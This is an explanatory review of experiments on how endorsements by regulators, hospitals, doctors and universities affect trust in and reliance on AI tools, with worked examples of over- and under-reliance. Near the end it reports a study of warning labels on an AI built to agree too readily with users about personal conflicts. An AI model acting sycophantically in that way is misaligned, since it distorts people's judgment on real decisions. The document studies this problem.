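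Oreopoulos and Low describe a randomized study by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. Schools have good reason to endorse the restricted version, but students who want quick answers can open an ordinary chatbot instead. If they do, sustained use will be higher for the chatbot, even though they learn less from it.

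## Controlled experiments on endorsement, trust and reliance

A usage log shows how often a student opens a chatbot but not whether she checks its answers. If her university's backing makes her check less, she will accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. Researchers count both by asking people questions with known answers and controlling how often the AI is wrong.

### Counting right and wrong answers accepted

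Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used a common procedure. Each participant answered a question alone, then saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The researchers looked only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because people who already agreed with the AI had no reason to switch. From these cases they calculated two rates:

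Over-reliance = wrong AI answers the person switched to / all wrong AI answers

Under-reliance = right AI answers the person did not switch to / all right AI answers

*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler method with 50 undergraduates. The students solved 14 programming problems with a chatbot's help, and the researchers had planted errors in six of its recommendations. Over-reliance was the share of the six flawed recommendations that a student followed, and under-reliance was the share of the eight sound ones that a student rejected. The students didn't answer alone first, so the over-reliance measure includes any mistakes they would have made anyway.

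In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance in ways like these. They argue that trust questionnaires can't replace such measures, because some people have to rely on a system they distrust. Counting how often people agree with the AI isn't enough either, because someone who accepts every answer from a very accurate system will do well even if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

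These measures work only for questions with a clear right answer, but a chatbot's reply can be partly correct or a matter of opinion (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). The experiments therefore cover diagnosis and programming better than career advice.

### When accepting more answers helps

Suppose a woman uses an AI tool to answer yes-or-no questions. She decides correctly whenever she accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. She accepts 80% of the tool's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. An endorsement then makes her less critical and raises both rates by 15 percentage points, to 95% and 55%. Her under-reliance (rejecting right answers) falls from 20% to 5%, and her over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) rises from 40% to 55%.

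The table shows how many correct decisions she makes per 100 questions with an accurate and an inaccurate tool.

| Tool's accuracy | Without endorsement | With endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76 | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 45 = 85 |
| 40% | 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 60 = 68 | 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 45 = 65 |

Over-reliance rises by the same 15 points with both tools, so a rise in over-reliance doesn't prove that an endorsement did harm. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, this endorsement helps whenever the tool is right more than half the time.

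But following a wrong diagnosis can be much worse than ignoring a right one. Suppose that accepting a right answer gains one unit, accepting a wrong one costs five, and rejecting an answer gains and costs nothing. With accuracy p, the endorsement changes her average result per question by

0.15p − 5 × 0.15(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. With the 80% tool, she accepts 12 more right answers and three more wrong ones per 100 questions, a net change of 12 − 15 = −3 units. She makes nine more correct decisions and is still worse off.

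An endorser who doesn't know a tool's accuracy can't tell whether it is above the threshold. Germany's health regulator is in a similar position when it lists an app before the app's maker has proved a benefit.

The endorsement also doesn't help the woman tell right answers from wrong ones, since she accepts right answers 40 percentage points more often than wrong ones with or without it. A hospital might widen that difference by telling its doctors which diseases its software often misses, but general praise probably wouldn't.

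### Approval by regulators, hospitals and doctors

Most experiments on official backing for AI use imaginary tools and measure what people say they would choose or trust. The largest, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 3,000 American adults. Respondents imagined having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. They saw pairs of visits that differed at random in six features, and chose one visit from each pair. The table shows how much some of these features raised the chance of a visit being chosen.

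| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous hospital group | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, instead of worse | 19.1 |
| AI as good as a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
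| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |

The best performance added 32.5 points and FDA approval added 11.1. By the two-by-two standard, quality mattered more than endorsement, since an excellent AI without approval would beat a poor one with it by about 21 points. But few hospitals would consider an AI that is worse than a general practitioner. Improving an AI from a general practitioner's level to a specialist's added only 5.7 points, about half as much as FDA approval. Approval could therefore decide the choice between two reasonably good tools.

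As in Xie and Or's experiment, people knew how good each tool was, so the figures may understate how much approval influences real patients.

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, asked 340 American patients to compare labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Information about regulatory approval raised the chance that patients would trust a device by 19.3 points, high rather than low performance raised it by 16.6, and endorsement by medical experts raised it by 7.3. Approval mattered somewhat less when patients said which device they would use, adding 13.3 points, while performance added 14.9 and expert endorsement added 9.0.

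The 7 to 9 points for experts may understate the effect of a doctor's advice, because Zhu and colleagues asked all participants to imagine that their own health care provider had recommended using such a device. The experiment therefore measured what further experts add to that recommendation.

*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) analyzes answers from 2,472 Americans who chose between a specialist doctor and an AI clinic. The survey experiment, run in early 2021 before ChatGPT was released, varied what the patient's own doctor said. The odds of choosing the AI clinic were 1.25 times as high when the doctor steered patients toward it, and 1.48 times as high when the doctor said that studies had proved it more accurate than specialists. If 45% would otherwise have chosen the AI clinic, those odds would raise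 the share to about 51% and 55%, respectively.

In the steering message, the doctor said he had long been recommending the AI clinic to all his patients and that a nurse had already confirmed available appointments, so the message also offered some convenience. The claim about accuracy also came from the doctor, so it was partly an endorsement. The confidence intervals overlap (1.05 to 1.50 and 1.24 to 1.77), so it is unclear whether the claim about accuracy had the larger effect.

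### A certificate that made little difference

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker effects of official backing. 520 people in Germany were asked to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. One group had a human adviser, and the other three had the same AI. Of those three, one got no information about the AI's quality, another read that it had a certificate from TÜV, an inspection body that Germans know for testing cars, and the third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it worked correctly.

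Average trust in the AI was 3.16 out of 5 without any assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The average sums invested were €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the certificate's effect on the sum invested runs from roughly −€4,900 to €10,400, so the certificate could still have a moderate effect. The money was imaginary, so the sums measure stated intentions rather than behavior.

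The wording of the certificate may explain part of the result. Tausch and colleagues told participants that the certificate covered standards and processes and did not ensure that the AI worked correctly, so people who understood this had little reason to invest more.

The way participants saw the options may also matter. People who compare an approved tool with an unapproved one can't miss the difference, but Tausch and colleagues showed each person only one adviser. A patient whose doctor offers a single app also has nothing to compare it with, so the 11 points for FDA approval may be too high for that patient.

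Participants later read that the adviser had either earned 10% or lost 3% a year. After this news, the difference in trust between advisers with gains and those with losses was much larger than the earlier difference between certified and uncertified advisers, which suggests that a visible result can quickly outweigh a certificate.

People can also read more into a seal than the issuer intends. Tausch and colleagues cite Houston and Taylor's study of early online shopping, in which a seal for business and security practices made customers expect better products. A clinician's recommendation could have a similar effect. In *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, an interview study of people who use AI health apps, one user said that if a therapist recommended an app and it clearly helped, "I don't think I'd question the data that is being collected". But a therapist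 may know that an app helps patients without knowing what its maker does with their data.

### When a doctor's involvement doesn't help

Being told that a doctor was involved doesn't always make people trust AI more. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed people four written answers to medical questions, for example about quitting smoking. Each participant read that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. Everyone saw the same answers, which ChatGPT had drafted and a doctor had checked.

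In the first of two experiments, 1,050 participants rated the answers as less reliable if they believed that an AI had been involved. Ratings were 0.28 standard deviations lower for the AI alone than for the doctor, and 0.29 lower for the AI with a doctor, so the doctor's involvement restored none of the lost trust. In the second experiment, 1,230 participants in Britain were also less willing to follow the advice if they believed that an AI had contributed to it.

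At the end of the second experiment, Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. Of those who thought the platform used doctors, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% of those who thought it used an AI and 22.9% of those who thought doctors reviewed the AI's answers. The share was 4.4 points higher with doctors reviewing the AI than with the AI alone, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 10. People who rated AI advice as less reliable were still about as willing to look at the tool. But saving a link is only a small sign of interest, and nobody could go on to use the platform because it didn't exist.

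Doctors may lose credibility by associating themselves with AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* showed 1,276 American adults fictional advertisements for family doctors. Participants rated doctors as less competent and less trustworthy if the advertisement mentioned that they used AI. A recommendation from such a doctor might therefore carry less weight, though the experiment did not test recommendations.

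Other experiments suggest that people do prefer the same advice when it is attributed to an expert. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated AI-written advice 0.47 standard deviations higher in quality with an "Expert" label than with no label. But that label hid the AI's involvement, while an institution that endorses an AI tool does so openly. The result from Reis and colleagues is closer to a real endorsement because participants knew that both an AI and a doctor were involved.

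*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* reports a preregistered experiment in which people found advice from a nurse somewhat more credible than advice from an AI. Whether the advice seemed intuitive made a larger difference, whoever gave it. People are therefore especially likely to rely too little on a correct but surprising answer, and an endorsement might help most in that case. It could do the most harm when a wrong answer sounds plausible, since people are already inclined to accept it.

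### Beliefs planted before people use a tool

According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues randomly divided 310 people into three groups before they talked to a mental-health chatbot for about 30 minutes. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about users' well-being, another that it had no motives, and the third that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

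Most people who were told that the chatbot cared (88%) or had no motives (79%) believed what they were told, but only 44% of those told that it would deceive them did. The chatbots were the same, yet people in the "caring" group rated the mental-health advice as more effective than the other groups did.

MIT Media Lab's *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* describes an experiment that randomly varied both what people were led to believe about a chatbot and whether it ran on GPT-3 or ELIZA. This is closer to the two-by-two design than most of the other experiments. The planted beliefs had stronger effects with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, whereas in the invented figures used earlier, a recommendation helped the weak tool more. The difference may be because ELIZA's limits are hard to miss.

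Believing that the chatbot cared also led people to write more positive messages, and it replied more positively in turn. An endorsement can therefore change a chatbot's replies as well as how people see or use it, which makes endorsement and quality harder to separate than with a fixed tool, such as a set of written lessons.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues did not measure whether people followed the advice or returned for more. The statements came from researchers and concerned the chatbot's motives, so a hospital's assurance that a chatbot is accurate might have a different effect.

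In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. The researchers falsely told the students in one round that AI was correcting their movements, and in another that AI was using signals from a sensor on their hand. The students expected to do better with the supposed AI, but they were no faster or more accurate with it, and afterward they rated the mouse as no easier to use. The researchers had planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed small ones.

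The results of similar experiments vary. Von Felten and colleagues describe one in which people with sham AI support still believed after the task that they had done better, although they hadn't. In another, by Leffrang and Mueller, calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed people's opinion of it but not how much they followed its advice. The Bayesian example suggests that a false belief would last longer with a therapy chatbot than with a computer mouse, because people can feel at once whether a mouse is working well, while a chatbot's failures are harder to see.

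### From trust to reliance

None of these experiments randomly varied an institution's backing and then counted how many of the tool's right and wrong answers people accepted. The evidence that backing affects over-reliance is therefore indirect. Some experiments show that backing can raise trust, and others show that people who trust a tool more accept more of its mistakes.

The clearest figures on mistakes come from the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study. Each doctor diagnosed 30 imaginary patients with help from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. After every case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When their trust was high before a case, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% otherwise. When it was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

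If a hospital's endorsement moved doctors from lower to high trust, and trust itself caused the difference, they would accept 18 more of every 100 wrong diagnoses they had initially disagreed with. That is close to the 15 points in the worked example. A doctor who starts with low trust would have more to gain, because she rejects so many right diagnoses.

But trust may not be the cause, because the researchers didn't assign it at random. A doctor who is unsure of her own diagnoses, for example, may both trust the AI more and accept more of its answers. Each version of the experiment also included only about 20 doctors. Their trust came from watching the AI succeed and fail, and trust based on a hospital's endorsement might have a weaker effect.

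Trust leaves much of the variation in reliance unexplained. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on checking factual claims with AI, trust correlated with following the AI's recommendation at 0.43, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in reliance. Participants who trusted the AI more also used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). An endorsement that raises trust might therefore discourage the checking that would reveal mistakes.

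In Pitts and colleagues' study, students who followed more of the flawed recommendations trusted the chatbot more afterward (correlation 0.44, 95% interval about 0.19 to 0.64), but their general trust in AI before the task did not significantly predict over-reliance. Since an endorsement usually comes before use, the second result is evidence against a simple path from endorsement through trust to over-reliance. Trust may instead have come from use, if students who didn't notice the errors thought the chatbot was helping. However, the researchers measured prior trust in AI tools in general, not in this chatbot, and with 50 students they could have missed a weak link.

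### Students who rely on AI they distrust

Some people rely on AI even though they don't trust it much. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students while the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but said they seldom asked the assistants for help because they feared looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They used AI instead because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student called AI terrible at math but said it was the only option at 2 a.m.

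Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance can operate independently. They studied eight students from one field, too few to show how common this is, and the students reported their own habits. Frequent use also isn't the same as over-reliance.

The interviews and the experiments are compatible because they compare different things. A teaching assistant and a chatbot differ greatly in convenience, which can easily outweigh a difference in trust. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study all had the same AI on the same screen, so convenience was constant and trust could matter more. Trust may therefore have little influence on whether a student opens a chatbot at night but more on whether she accepts its answer.

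A university that pays for a chatbot could therefore increase students' reliance on it without changing their opinion of it. Trust surveys before and after the purchase would not detect that effect. Ibrahim and colleagues list other reasons for relying on AI that have little to do with trust, such as saving time and reducing workload.

### Stating accuracy and limits

The most obvious remedy for misplaced trust is for institutions to state a tool's accuracy whenever they recommend it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the labels gave the heartbeat app's performance alongside other information, such as approval. Patients trusted high-performing apps more than low-performing ones, which suggests that many of them took the figures into account.

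High performance raised trust by 22.0 points among patients with high health literacy, but by only 11.1 among those with low literacy, who find health information hard to read. It raised intended use by 21.4 and 7.7 points, respectively. Regulatory approval also had a smaller effect on patients with low literacy, so a simple seal of approval may not solve the problem for them.

Patients seem to want information about an AI tool's accuracy, limits and approval. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, an interview study of labels that included this information, some participants said the list of limits would prompt them to ask their clinician questions. The researchers did not test whether the labels helped people accept the tool's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

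If people know only that a tool is right 80% of the time, they can decide how far to trust it overall, but they can't tell which answers are wrong. In the worked example, a general accuracy figure would help the woman realize that the endorsement had made her too trusting for a task in which mistakes have serious consequences. She might then accept fewer answers, both right and wrong.

Warnings can also change opinions more than behavior. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with an AI designed to agree with them too readily. A plain notice that it was an AI had no detectable effect. Two stronger warnings described its tendency to agree and the effect this could have. They lowered trust in its performance by about 0.11 standard deviations, and people said they were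 slightly less likely to return. These warnings had little effect on how much the AI influenced people.

### Help with individual answers

Srinivasan and Thomason tested remedies applied to individual answers. When a participant's trust was low, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and when trust was high, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. This reduced inappropriate reliance (over-reliance and under-reliance together) by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but pauses at low trust did not reduce under-reliance.

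Such help could make an endorsement beneficial even when mistakes are expensive. Suppose that the woman in the worked example has the 80% tool, and that reasons against its answers lower her acceptance of right answers from 95% to 92% and of wrong ones from 55% to 45%. With a gain of one for each right answer accepted and a cost of five for each wrong one, her results per 100 questions are:

No endorsement: 64 − 5 × 8 = 24

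Endorsement: 76 − 5 × 11 = 21

Endorsement and reasons against the answers: 73.6 − 5 × 9 = 28.6

Real remedies don't always work this well. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved reliance, five found that it worsened reliance, and six found no clear effect. For example, an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Srinivasan and Thomason may have avoided this by giving supporting reasons only to people with low trust.

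To do so, they had to ask participants about their trust after every question, which would annoy most people at work. They also tried to estimate trust from behavior during the task, such as whether a person had accepted earlier answers, but the estimates were too inaccurate to show when trust was unusually high or low.
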